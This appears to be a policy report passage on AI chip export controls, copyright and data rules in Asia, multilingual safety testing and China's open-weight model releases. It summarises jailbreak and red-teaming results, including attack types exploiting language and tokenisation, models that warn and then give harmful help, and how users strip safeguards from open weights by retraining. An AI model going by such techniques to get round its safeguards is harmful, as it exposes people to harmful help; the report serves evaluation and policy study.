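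Keeping out the H200 also did China less harm while its leading developers could rent better chips abroad. In mid-November the United States restricted such rentals, and Nvidia, without giving a reason, stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. Beijing could still admit the stock in Hong Kong. If it does so now, that would suggest it kept the chips out earlier partly because its developers had an alternative.

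### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer can train a model without bringing chips into China by renting processors in Malaysia, sending its code and data there over the internet, and receiving the finished weights the same way. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had long advised that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. After the early controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review. Some of those chips were probably smuggled into China, but operators had little need to smuggle chips they could apparently rent out legally.

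The American rule of 19 November 2026 restricts remote access to AI chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence for AI chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that gives companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a job between two buildings.

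The threshold is about 758 H200s or 334 B200s. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H200s would take about five months to do the computation that Epoch AI estimates was used to train DeepSeek's R1, and nearly 40 years for Grok 3's. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips to experiment or adapt a model, but hardly enough to train a new frontier model from scratch. The limit appears to apply to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined, so it is tighter for an operator with many of them.

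Suppliers have to collect the data centre's own checks on its customers, including checks on who owns those customers. If the operator refuses to provide this information or cannot do so, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the prohibited use. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops. Data centres that already provide significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS reviews applications case by case, so the rule does not ban large rentals outright.

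The rule's text covers only data centres outside the United States, so The National Law Review concludes that it does not apply to Chinese companies renting chips inside the country. The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had supported a bill to give it explicit authority over remote access, and the House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, but it never became law. BIS now maintains that a Chinese company renting more than half of a foreign data centre's compute has needed to be covered by a licence since 2023. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. A successful court challenge could let Chinese companies rent chips abroad again, at least until Congress acts.

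Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects to lose no revenue because other customers are waiting for its chips, but that the investment bank Jefferies forecast the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. If Nvidia is right, the restricted chips will go to developers outside China, so the rule will affect the distribution of the world's compute more than the total amount.

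### What the host countries gain and accept

Hosting data centres brings investment, tax revenue and work for builders and power companies. It also puts scarce chips where local developers can use them, as HUMAIN plans to do for its Arabic models. Southeast Asian operators also gained Chinese customers in the years when, under American controls, Chinese companies could rent the best Nvidia chips but not buy them.

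In return, the hosts accept American conditions on what happens in their data centres. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. Chips going to the United Arab Emirates also need licences, unless the transaction involves only preapproved organisations, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The headquarters exemption favours American cloud companies. A Malaysian operator with a large Chinese tenant may have to choose between keeping the tenant and getting new chips.

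Many operators are not ready to do the required checks. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give them the right to find out who their customers' customers are. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their processor imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The American government has also threatened measures such as import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

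The licence requirement covers all four Southeast Asian host countries, so none of them can win much business from the others by vetting Chinese customers less strictly. Outside pressure has limited a kind of undercutting that neighbours competing for investment find hard to prevent by themselves. The same approach could support a rule on safety testing, but the present conditions concern only who uses the chips.

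### What Congress may add

Three bills would write much of this policy into law and extend it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that in early December they cleared the last committee objection to being added to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three bills are likely to become law, although neither chamber had voted on the final text.

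The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad. In January a House committee voted 42 to 2 for a version that would also let Congress stop individual export licences, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, opposed that bill. By November the White House was supplying language for it but had not endorsed any of the three bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

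The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to track their location or monitor stock. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Around the time of the committee's decision, Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can locate its processors for government audits.

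The Match Act covers sales of chipmaking machines to China. American officials would first negotiate with allies over these sales, and the administration would then impose controls on foreign companies itself. Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML are among the main targets. A late change would let such companies, with Washington's permission, keep servicing restricted machines already in China, which cannot run for long without maintenance.

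### Memory, fabrication, materials and rare earths

Chinese AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and Washington, rather than Seoul, has used South Korea's strong position in this memory as leverage over China. The December 2024 American rule restricted sales of the memory to China, and Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024) describes the American measures as intended to delay advanced AI in China and hold back its chip industry. Samsung and SK Hynix also have factories in China that need American-controlled machines. Their standing permission to import these machines has been replaced by annual licences, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). South Korea could hardly use its memory to press for something Washington opposed while these companies have to reapply every year.

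A Chinese company barred from buying Nvidia's processors could try to design its own and have Taiwan's TSMC make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for chipmakers and packaging companies to prevent this. These companies must presume that certain advanced chips fall under the AI controls unless the designer has approval or other evidence shows that the chip is harmless. The November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption. Chinese contacts told Graylin and colleagues that they thought it more realistic to ask for access to TSMC than to extreme ultraviolet machines.

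Japan has more control over its exports of chipmaking equipment, which its government restricted in 2023. The United States tried to match the Japanese and Dutch lists in its own rules that October. The Match Act would reduce Japan's freedom to decide how tightly to restrict these exports. Restrictions can cost an ally a lot of business; the Dutch firm ASML, for example, expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Japan also has influence through its wafers and other materials, but cutting them off would hurt chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea too if supplies ran short or China retaliated.

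China has responded by using its hold over rare earths. In October 2025 the commerce ministry announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the products' value. It planned to review applications related to advanced chips case by case. Like the American controls, the Chinese rules covered goods made in other countries.

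The two governments agreed a truce within weeks. China suspended the October controls, and the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule, which had extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. The American suspension ends on 9 November 2026, according to K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025). China's rare-earth controls thus helped it win a pause in one American control. After the remote-access rule appeared, China's commerce ministry again promised countermeasures but did not specify them.

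### Whether chip controls make AI safer

The safety argument for chip controls is that a longer lead would let American developers test for longer without being overtaken, as in the race model. Chip shortages may also delay the day when a Chinese company publishes the weights of a model that can do serious damage.

American export controls on chips seem to slow Chinese AI developers, who pay inflated prices, spend engineering time on weaker chips and depend on foreign data centres. Yet Chinese models trailed American ones by only months on average from 2023 to 2025, with the controls in force throughout. The gap might have been smaller without the controls, but it is still narrow enough that American developers have to worry about their Chinese rivals.

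There is less evidence that the leading companies use the time for caution. The official reasons for the chip rules are national security and American technological leadership, and none of the rules requires an American developer to slow down or test more. The White House accord of September 2026 does not limit speed either. Unless another rule or promise commits a company to using its lead for extra testing, it can just as easily use the lead to get further ahead.

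Critics reply that export controls create the competitors they are supposed to hold back. The Townhall piece compares them with a 1998 American law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and the American industry suffered. China has made similar progress with chipmaking equipment, where the share of domestically developed machines rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% by the end of 2025, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s caution about Nvidia’s advanced chips only prudent*.

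The comparison has limits, since China still has no substitute for the most advanced lithography machines. Beijing also kept out most of the H200s that Washington was willing to sell, which suggests it would have built up Huawei even under looser controls. Selling more chips might slow that effort a little but probably would not end it.

Several Chinese developers told Graylin and colleagues that a shortage of compute leaves less for safety testing and makes laboratories more likely to cut corners. This is plausible, since a company with too few chips will serve paying customers first, but developers who want to buy chips also have an interest in saying so. Their laboratories generally treat safety as regulatory compliance, so there is little reason to expect them to use extra chips for tests that no regulator requires.

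The damage to cooperation may be more serious. The Chinese participants whom Graylin and colleagues met named export controls and blacklists as their main grievance, ahead of tariffs. They were willing to work on shared safety tests but doubted that the United States would keep an agreement. Graylin and colleagues conclude that the controls do hurt China, but that further tightening achieves less and does more harm to trust. That seems a fair reading of the evidence up to mid-2026. The November rule is harder to judge, because it targets the foreign rentals on which China's best training runs depended, and its effects will take months to appear.

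Chip controls could still help safety more directly. To enforce the November rule, data centres must know which customers use large amounts of compute, and the Chip Security Act would help governments locate chips. An agreement to limit or inspect very large training runs would need much the same information. For now, however, the checks are based on the nationality of the customer and its owners, so a non-Chinese company training a dangerous model in the same data centre would pass them.

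## Data: localisation, copyright and local languages

Besides chips, AI developers need text, speech and images to train their models. Governments can let them copy published work without permission, restrict the export of valuable data, or pay to collect material in languages that the internet covers poorly. Depending on these choices, authors may lose the right to refuse the use of their work or to be paid for it, and people whose messages or medical records end up in a training set may lose control over who uses that data.

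### Who may train on copyrighted work

Training a model involves copying works into a dataset, and copyright law normally requires the owner's permission for this. Some countries make an exception for text and data mining, in which a computer analyses large numbers of works for patterns.

Japan and Singapore have broad copyright exceptions that cover commercial AI developers. Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, in force since 2019, allows people to use a work for purposes other than enjoying the thoughts or feelings it expresses, unless the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs in 2024 excludes some training, such as training meant to make a model reproduce the creative expression of particular works. Section 244 of Singapore's Copyright Act, in force since 2021, allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for "computational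 data analysis", and contracts cannot override this permission. Copyright owners in both countries have far less power to refuse than those in the EU, who can opt out in machine-readable form (Legal 500, *Can A Publisher Say No To AI*, 2026). Both exceptions predate ChatGPT, so the current AI race did not cause them, but they put pressure on neighbouring countries that want to attract developers.

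India has no such exception. In December 2025 a government committee proposed a mandatory licence. Developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, owners could not refuse, and a central body would collect royalties set as a percentage of revenue. Developers would pay only once they had commercialised their product, according to Informist's *Govt recommends blanket licence for AI cos to use copyright protected works* (2025). The committee rejected both the free exception that technology companies wanted and the voluntary licensing that creators preferred, as EU IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025) notes. The plan has since stalled, with no final version published since public comments closed in February, according to Hindustan Times' *Government panel to study AI-copyright hasn’t met since June* (2026).

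An Indian court has provisionally allowed training without payment. The news agency ANI had sued OpenAI for training on its articles, and on 24 July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused an interim injunction. The judge accepted that storing articles for training is copying, but found that it counted as fair dealing for research even when a commercial company did it. ANI has appealed, and the finding does not bind the final judgment. For now, Indian authors are worse off than under the committee's plan, which would have paid them.

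The judge also found, again provisionally, that the court had jurisdiction even though OpenAI trained its models abroad, because OpenAI's access to ANI's content began in India. If higher courts agree, developers will not be able to avoid Indian copyright law just by training elsewhere. The order leaves open whether a chatbot may fetch and summarise a new article while answering a question, a use that competes with the publisher more directly than training does.

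China and South Korea had no specific text-mining exception at the end of 2025. South Korean developers rely on a general fair-use clause, under which courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the amount copied and the effect on the market. In January 2025, three broadcasters sued Naver for training AI on their news. China's generative AI rules forbid providers from infringing copyright in training, but a Hangzhou court in 2024 favoured treating training more leniently than model output. It held an AI platform liable for helping users generate pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman.

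CreativeFirst, which campaigns for rights holders, says the AI industry is pushing for text-mining exceptions to copyright in several Asian countries. The industry did lobby for one in India, but governments have not simply granted what it wants. Vietnam's legislature passed an exception in December 2025, and four months later the government limited it to non-commercial use. A country that wants an AI industry may also have publishers and film studios to protect, which India's committee gave as a reason for rejecting a free exception, according to Asia AI Policy Monitor's *#39 Asia AI Policy*.

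### Keeping data in the country

Data localisation rules require companies to store or process data inside a country, or restrict what they can send abroad. China has the strictest rules of the four countries compared here. Since 2017, operators of critical infrastructure have had to store personal data and "important data" in China, and they need a government security assessment to export it. Other companies need an assessment if they export important data, or personal data on more than a million people in a year. In March 2024, when foreign investment was falling, Beijing exempted many smaller transfers, which fits the idea that governments loosen rules to attract investors.

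Since 2018, India's central bank has required payment companies to store payment data only in India. The 2023 data protection act allows other personal data to leave the country unless the government restricts the destination. Rules issued in November 2025 let the government order large data holders to keep specified data in India.

Vietnam's Decree 53 of 2022 required domestic companies to store certain user data in the country and let the Ministry of Public Security order some foreign companies to do the same. In July 2026, a new cybersecurity law replaced the one the decree was based on, so the decree alone is no longer a reliable guide to the rules. Asia AI Policy Monitor treats Vietnam's separate AI law as industrial policy intended to bring data, compute and talent into the country.

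Indonesia is making it easier to transfer personal data abroad. Its Regulation 33 of 2026 allows transfers to countries whose protection Indonesia considers adequate, or within a corporate group that has binding rules, according to The Jakarta Post's *New data rules could unlock cross-border data flows* (2026). In mid-November, SSEK Law Firm's *Indonesia’s New Personal Data Protection Regulation* (2026) was still advising businesses to prepare before the regulation took effect. A&O Shearman's *PDP Law Implementing Regulation* (2026) notes that several important provisions depend on a data protection authority that the government has not yet created.

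Indonesia has less freedom to change its data rules than its regulation suggests. In a February 2026 trade agreement with the United States, it promised not to require data localisation and to recognise American privacy protection as adequate, according to Savage Minds' *Data Shapes Sovereignty*, an opinion piece critical of the deal. Indonesia did not yet have an authority that could assess that protection. The United States cut its tariff on Indonesian goods from 32% to 19%.

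Localisation helps domestic cloud companies and data-centre operators, whose customers can no longer take their business abroad. It can also help foreign companies that can afford to build data centres locally, since smaller foreign rivals may not be able to. In China, foreign cloud companies also need a local partner; 21Vianet, a Chinese company, operates Microsoft's Azure there. Local AI developers may lose out if they have to pay more for storage and computing.

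Chinese companies can also benefit from localisation rules. Lee (2026), in *China's Plan to Win the AI Race in Southeast Asia*, argues that the stricter localisation the Philippine government considered would have deepened the country's reliance on data centres built and managed by Chinese companies. Google sponsored the research and has an interest in data moving freely, but the general point is sound. If a country with few data centres of its own requires data to be stored locally, it may still depend on foreign companies to run the storage.

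Storing data locally does not necessarily keep it private. Under the CLOUD Act, American authorities can demand data that American companies store overseas, so an Indonesian data centre run by an American company offers limited protection from those authorities. Localisation also makes it easier for a country's own authorities to obtain the data. A developer can still train a model inside the country and send the weights abroad, along with any personal details the model has memorised.

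### Public collections of local languages

English and a few other languages dominate the internet, so models tend to work less well in languages such as Khmer or Telugu. Companies have little commercial reason to collect more material in a language whose speakers are few or poor, and some governments have started collecting it themselves.

India's government launched Bhashini in 2022 to build translation and speech tools for the 22 languages listed in the constitution. The programme collects text and recorded speech, partly from volunteers. In March 2025, the government opened AI Kosh, a platform where developers can find datasets and models. In Singapore, the national programme AI Singapore works with Google on Project SEALD, which collects and publishes data in Southeast Asian languages, including Indonesian, Thai and Burmese. AI Singapore uses such data for its SEA-LION models, some of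 which are adapted from Google's Gemma.

Open datasets can help foreign developers as much as domestic ones. An open Telugu dataset may improve an American or Chinese model more than an Indian one if the foreign developer has more compute. That is a good result for a government that mainly wants AI to work well in its citizens' languages, but less good for one that wants to give local companies an advantage.

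### What English safety tests miss

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of earlier studies, reports that developers do much of their safety training in English and that its effects carry over poorly to languages with little training data. A model may have learned enough of a language to answer a harmful question but fail to identify it as one it should refuse. A translated English test can miss this failure because its questions may depend on foreign names, laws or customs.

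*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how safely models respond in different languages, led by Singapore's AI safety institute with counterparts in Japan, South Korea and six other jurisdictions. The testers started with 699 English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules). They translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, though some languages had only part of the set. Two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, answered the prompts. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and human reviewers checked its judgments.

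Human reviewers judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. Acceptability rates in other languages were generally slightly lower than in English, but all were within about 10–15% of it. The models did worst on jailbreaking prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, only about half of at least one model's answers to these prompts were acceptable. On privacy, however, English scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and 14% below for the other.

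The judging model was unreliable in several languages, disagreeing with the human reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu and 10.6% of Mandarin. In the most common type of disagreement, the judging model accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. The disagreement in Japanese was larger than the overall gap from English that the test was meant to detect, so automatic scoring alone could have hidden that gap.

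Vij and colleagues based their results on a single run per language and had few reviewers. Both models also date from 2024, so the exercise is more useful as a guide to testing than as evidence of how safe current models are.

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) covered 12 South Asian languages and found that safety judgments agreed across languages for only 12.8% of prompts. If this means agreement in all 12 languages, fairly modest inconsistency could produce the figure. For example, if each language independently gave the usual result 84% of the time, all 12 would give it for only about one prompt in eight. Some of the failures were refusals of harmless requests, which make a model less useful rather than dangerous.

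In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together more than 80 testers from 14 Asian countries, including China, to try to make AI applications leak protected information. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) gives success rates for four kinds of attack. Attacks that exploited differences between languages worked 59% of the time in regional languages and 48% in English. Attacks that exploited how a model breaks text into tokens worked 53% of the time in regional languages and 22% in English. Attacks based on social and cultural conventions worked more often in English (38%) than in regional languages (26%), and the fourth kind worked about equally well in both.

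An approach that worked in Vietnamese did not produce similar results in languages such as Malay, so developers cannot test a model in one Southeast Asian language and assume it is equally safe in the others. Testing in each language takes time and money, which a developer in a hurry may not spend on a small market. Governments can reduce the work and expense by sharing translations and reviewers, as they did in both exercises.

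### A Vietnamese dataset from collection to sale

Suppose a company in Hanoi builds a dataset from news articles and a bank's conversations with its customers. It trains a customer-service model on the dataset and wants to sell both to a buyer in Singapore.

Vietnam's Personal Data Protection Law and Decree 356, both in force since January 2026, govern the collection of customer conversations. A company must be able to prove that customers consented and cannot treat silence as consent (Vu, *Key Developments In Personal Data Protection Under Decree 356*, 2026). Customers who agreed to let a bank record their conversations may not have agreed to their use in AI training, so the company may need to ask them again (Vietnam Investment Review, *Artificial intelligence training policy must be clear*, 2026).

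Vietnam's amended Intellectual Property Law covers the articles, and the government's Decree 134 (2026) sets out how the law applies to AI training. The articles must be lawfully published, and the company must obtain them lawfully, without bypassing technical protections such as a paywall.

Once the company has the data, it needs access controls and security measures such as encryption, because Decree 356 treats customers' bank details and transaction histories as sensitive. Decree 134 requires the company to keep the training data and technical records for the authorities. The AI law contains a similar duty, according to Mondaq's update on Vietnamese law, *越南知识产权与人工智能法律更新*. Whether the conversations must stay on servers in Vietnam depends on the cybersecurity rules that replace Decree 53.

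Training on the articles is harder to justify. Decree 134 permits it only for non-commercial purposes, a limit that is not in the law itself. According to Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam redefining copyright for AI* (2026), the test is the purpose at the time of use, but royalties may fall due if a developer later sells the system. A company that plans to sell from the start, like this one, appears to need the owners' permission. The decree also lets owners opt out of AI training, but the opt-out does not apply to uses that meet all the conditions of the exception, so it adds little to the rights owners already have.

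The data protection law no longer applies to the conversations if the company removes everything that identifies a customer. But the rules do not define how thorough this removal has to be, and if the model later reveals who a customer is, its output counts as personal data.

To sell the dataset abroad, the company needs permission from the articles' owners, since the exception does not cover commercial sale. If the conversations still contain personal data, it must also assess the impact of the transfer. It can sell the conversations on a data trading platform only after de-identifying them, according to Mondaq's *New Decree Provides Guidance For Vietnam's Personal Data Protection Law*. Selling only the model avoids handing over the original files, but copyright royalties may still be due and the weights may contain memorised details.

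Decree 330, in force since 19 August 2026, sets the fines for breaking Vietnam's personal-data rules. According to Mondaq's *Vietnam Issues Cybersecurity And Personal Data Protection Sanctions Decree*, the maximum fine is 70 million dong (about $2,600) for violating the consent rules and 5% of the previous year's revenue for violating the cross-border transfer rules. A company with revenue of 100 billion dong (about $3.8 million) could therefore be fined up to 5 billion dong for a transfer violation, about 70 times the maximum for a consent violation. Although the authorities can also delete data collected without consent and confiscate the profits, the difference in fines suggests that the government is more concerned about data leaving Vietnam than about whether people agreed to its collection.

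## Why Chinese firms publish their models

*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Takshashila Institution, 2026) estimates that training a leading open-weight model in 2026 costs about $200 million. Most American developers try to recover this cost by keeping their weights private and charging for access. Most leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the models without paying the developer. Companies do this largely for business reasons, and the Chinese government encourages it for its own reasons.

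### What a company gains

Open release can make an unknown company famous. Moonshot AI's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so few users that the company decided to publish the weights of later models, according to Graham Webster and Kevin Xu's *Kimi’s Tightrope*. Z.ai also kept its flagship model closed in 2024, but switched to open release after the success of DeepSeek's R1. "You need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it," Li Zixuan, a director at Z.ai, said in an interview quoted in Cheung and Wang's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

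Li also gives trust as a reason. Many American companies will not send their code or customer records to a Chinese company's servers, but they may be willing to run a Chinese model on their own machines.

Publishing the weights also helps a company that is short of chips. Processors used to answer customers' questions are not available to train the next model. If other cloud companies host the model, they supply the processors. The model can then reach more people than the developer could serve itself, but the hosts collect the customers' money.

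When a firm publishes a model, outside developers adapt it to new languages and tasks, and the firm can learn from their changes. Researchers at Chinese laboratories also gain standing among peers abroad, as Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond DeepSeek*.

Companies that publish their models have to earn money indirectly. Alibaba hopes that people who use its Qwen models will rent its cloud servers. DeepSeek, which has no large cloud business, has reportedly installed models on the premises of Chinese public bodies. Meinhardt and colleagues were unsure in December 2025 whether such strategies would pay. Since then, Z.ai's annual recurring revenue has reached $1 billion, according to Business Standard's *China's Z.ai to rival Anthropic, OpenAI in coding with new AI model*. An open developer can therefore have substantial sales, though they may not cover the cost of training.

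### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, at first only through its own services, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Moonshot acknowledged in *Kimi K3* (2026) that the model trailed the best from Anthropic and OpenAI, but within a day of its launch it led a public ranking for building websites and other user interfaces. So many people tried to sign up that Moonshot had to pause registrations. It published the weights on 27 July, as it had promised.

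K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. It is a "mixture of experts", a network divided into many specialised parts, and it uses only 16 of its 896 experts at a time, so about 104 billion parameters are active at once, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. This reduces the computation needed, but whoever runs the model still has to keep all the weights in memory. At four bits each, the parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, and the full download is 1.56 terabytes. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI processors. At October's prices in mainland China, 64 of Nvidia's H200s would cost more than $7 million.

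So K3 is free to download but expensive to run, and most users will rent it from a cloud company. Moonshot wrote its licence with this in mind, requiring any business that sells access to language models and has revenue of more than $20 million a year to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* explains that the rule does not cover products in which the model is only one built-in feature. Companies can also use K3 internally without paying.

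The arrangement seems to have worked so far. Moonshot's revenue from selling access to its own servers reportedly tripled after the release (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). The licence also creates a political risk. An American cloud company could previously download a Chinese model and sell access to it without dealing with the developer. To sell access to K3, it needs a contract, and the US government has clearer powers to block a contract with a Chinese company than to stop people downloading a public file.

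### Companies that hold models back

Not all Chinese companies think open release is worthwhile. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, though it publishes some others. It was already a large, established technology company before it built Doubao, so it has less need for the publicity that helped Moonshot.

Alibaba has alternated between publishing its models and keeping them closed. It published most of the Qwen family but sold access to Qwen 3 Max only through its own servers. In January 2026 Chinese media described a dispute inside the company between engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who cared more about revenue from access. Alibaba then kept the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 closed, and Qwen 3.7 as well. On 19 July it announced that Qwen 3.8 would be open, according to ASPI's *AI Under Heaven*.

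That was two days after Xi Jinping praised "open source and openness" at a conference in Shanghai and three days after Moonshot launched K3. Alibaba may have been responding to Xi, Moonshot or both. Like Moonshot, it asked outside hosts for a share of their revenue.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Alibaba closed the best Qwen 3.6 model for business reasons. Alibaba is a large cloud provider with the servers to meet demand and wants customers to buy its other services. Staff disagree even at Moonshot, where technicians said in May that researchers favoured openness while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of a closed model, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. Start-ups may well lose interest in publishing their best models as they become better known and acquire more chips.

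### What the Chinese government gains

Open models help Chinese chipmakers, who can study the weights and adjust their processors and software to run a popular model well. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a number format that the company said was designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. Eight Chinese chipmakers had its V4 model running on their hardware the day it was released in spring 2026. Sharma points out that moving a Chinese model to American chips still takes only days, so this has not yet locked anyone into Chinese hardware. But open releases give Huawei and its domestic rivals customers and practice while they are short of capacity and software.

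The government also wants models that ministries, banks and the armed forces can run offline. An organization that has the weights can train a model further on classified data, and no foreign supplier can cut off its access. By March 2025, at least 72 local government agencies had built versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems. These are good reasons for Chinese agencies to have the weights but weaker reasons to publish them, since a developer could supply them privately.

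Influence abroad better explains why Chinese firms release their models worldwide. China offers its models to developing countries as a public good, while the best American models are mostly closed. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, argues that countries adopting Chinese models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and rules that come with them.

Sharma compares China's free models to the cheap loans it used to sell Huawei's and ZTE's telecoms equipment. In this account, a free model helps sell chips, cloud services and training, and countries come to depend on the supplier for the next release. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign AI" system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. The comparison is weaker for the model itself. Sharma acknowledges that a ministry can keep its copy of a Chinese model forever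 or switch to an American one within months, whereas a telephone network is hard to replace.

The Chinese government has promoted open-source technology since at least 2017, but it did not plan from the start for firms to publish their models. DeepSeek apparently had little or no direct state support when it made its breakthrough, and received official attention afterwards.

### How widely people use the models

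Most figures on adoption come from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Between August 2024 and August 2025 Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of its downloads and American developers for 15.8%, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Over the next 12 months the Chinese share was 41%, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*.

Outside developers also publish their own versions of existing models, called derivatives. Qwen had more than 100,000 derivatives in March 2026 and more than 200,000 by August. Chinese models were the basis for 63% of new derivatives on Hugging Face in September 2025. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* puts the figure at roughly 70% by autumn 2026, although that may refer to all derivatives, not just new ones.

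Some users of Chinese models are in countries that compete with China. The Japanese company Rakuten developed Rakuten AI 3.0 with government funding and launched it as Japan's largest model, but it turned out to be based on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Singapore's national AI programme has built a recent SEA-LION model on Qwen.

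On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years.

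These figures show that Chinese models are popular with developers, but they are a poor measure of how much people use them. A company may download a model once and serve millions of people with it, while a hobbyist may download ten and use none. The counts also favour small models. By 2 September people had downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.3 about 94,000 times and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash about 441,000 times, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. American companies could therefore earn most of the money even if Chinese models account for a large share of downloads.

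### Why published weights are harder to control

A company that keeps its model's weights private runs the model on servers it controls. It can watch for dangerous requests, block them and ban the people who make them. If someone discovers a new way around the safeguards, the company can change the model for everyone at once or switch it off.

Publishing a model's weights removes most of the ways to control it after release. Users can copy the files to any number of computers, and neither the developer nor a regulator can find out where all the copies are. The developer can publish a safer version later but cannot make anyone delete the old one.

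The safeguards are also easier to remove. Some are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs, and a user who runs the model can leave them out. Others come from the developer training the model to refuse certain requests. Users can retrain it on examples in which it complies, which takes far less compute than the original training. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that removing the safeguards is often easy.

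Finally, when a model is open, a government has no single company to supervise. It can order the developer of a closed model to report misuse or withdraw the service, but an open model may run on the servers of dozens of cloud companies in different countries, and on private machines whose owners report to nobody. Moonshot's licence may influence the large hosts, but criminals can ignore it.

The cost of hardware limits the danger somewhat. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of the largest models changes little for China's national security, because most people cannot run them on a threatening scale and the United States, which can, already has better ones. But a hacker needs far less capacity than a company with millions of customers, and can rent it, so this argument understates the danger. Prices are also falling. According to Axios' *China's new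 open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, could carry out tasks on a computer about as well as some leading American models at roughly half the running cost.

Webster makes a better argument for caution about the threat. An attacker also needs skill, time and a motive, so a new open model adds danger mainly if it helps people who have all three but lacked good enough tools. It is hard to know how many such people there are. Even a few would matter for biological weapons, because a single successful attack could kill a great many people.

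### Inspection, defence and independence

Openness also has safety benefits. Researchers can test a published model without asking the developer's permission, and they can repeat a test knowing that nobody has changed the model. Outsiders discovered that Rakuten's model drew on DeepSeek's by reading its configuration files. But Moonshot has not published all of K3's training data, and nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to rule out hidden behaviour.

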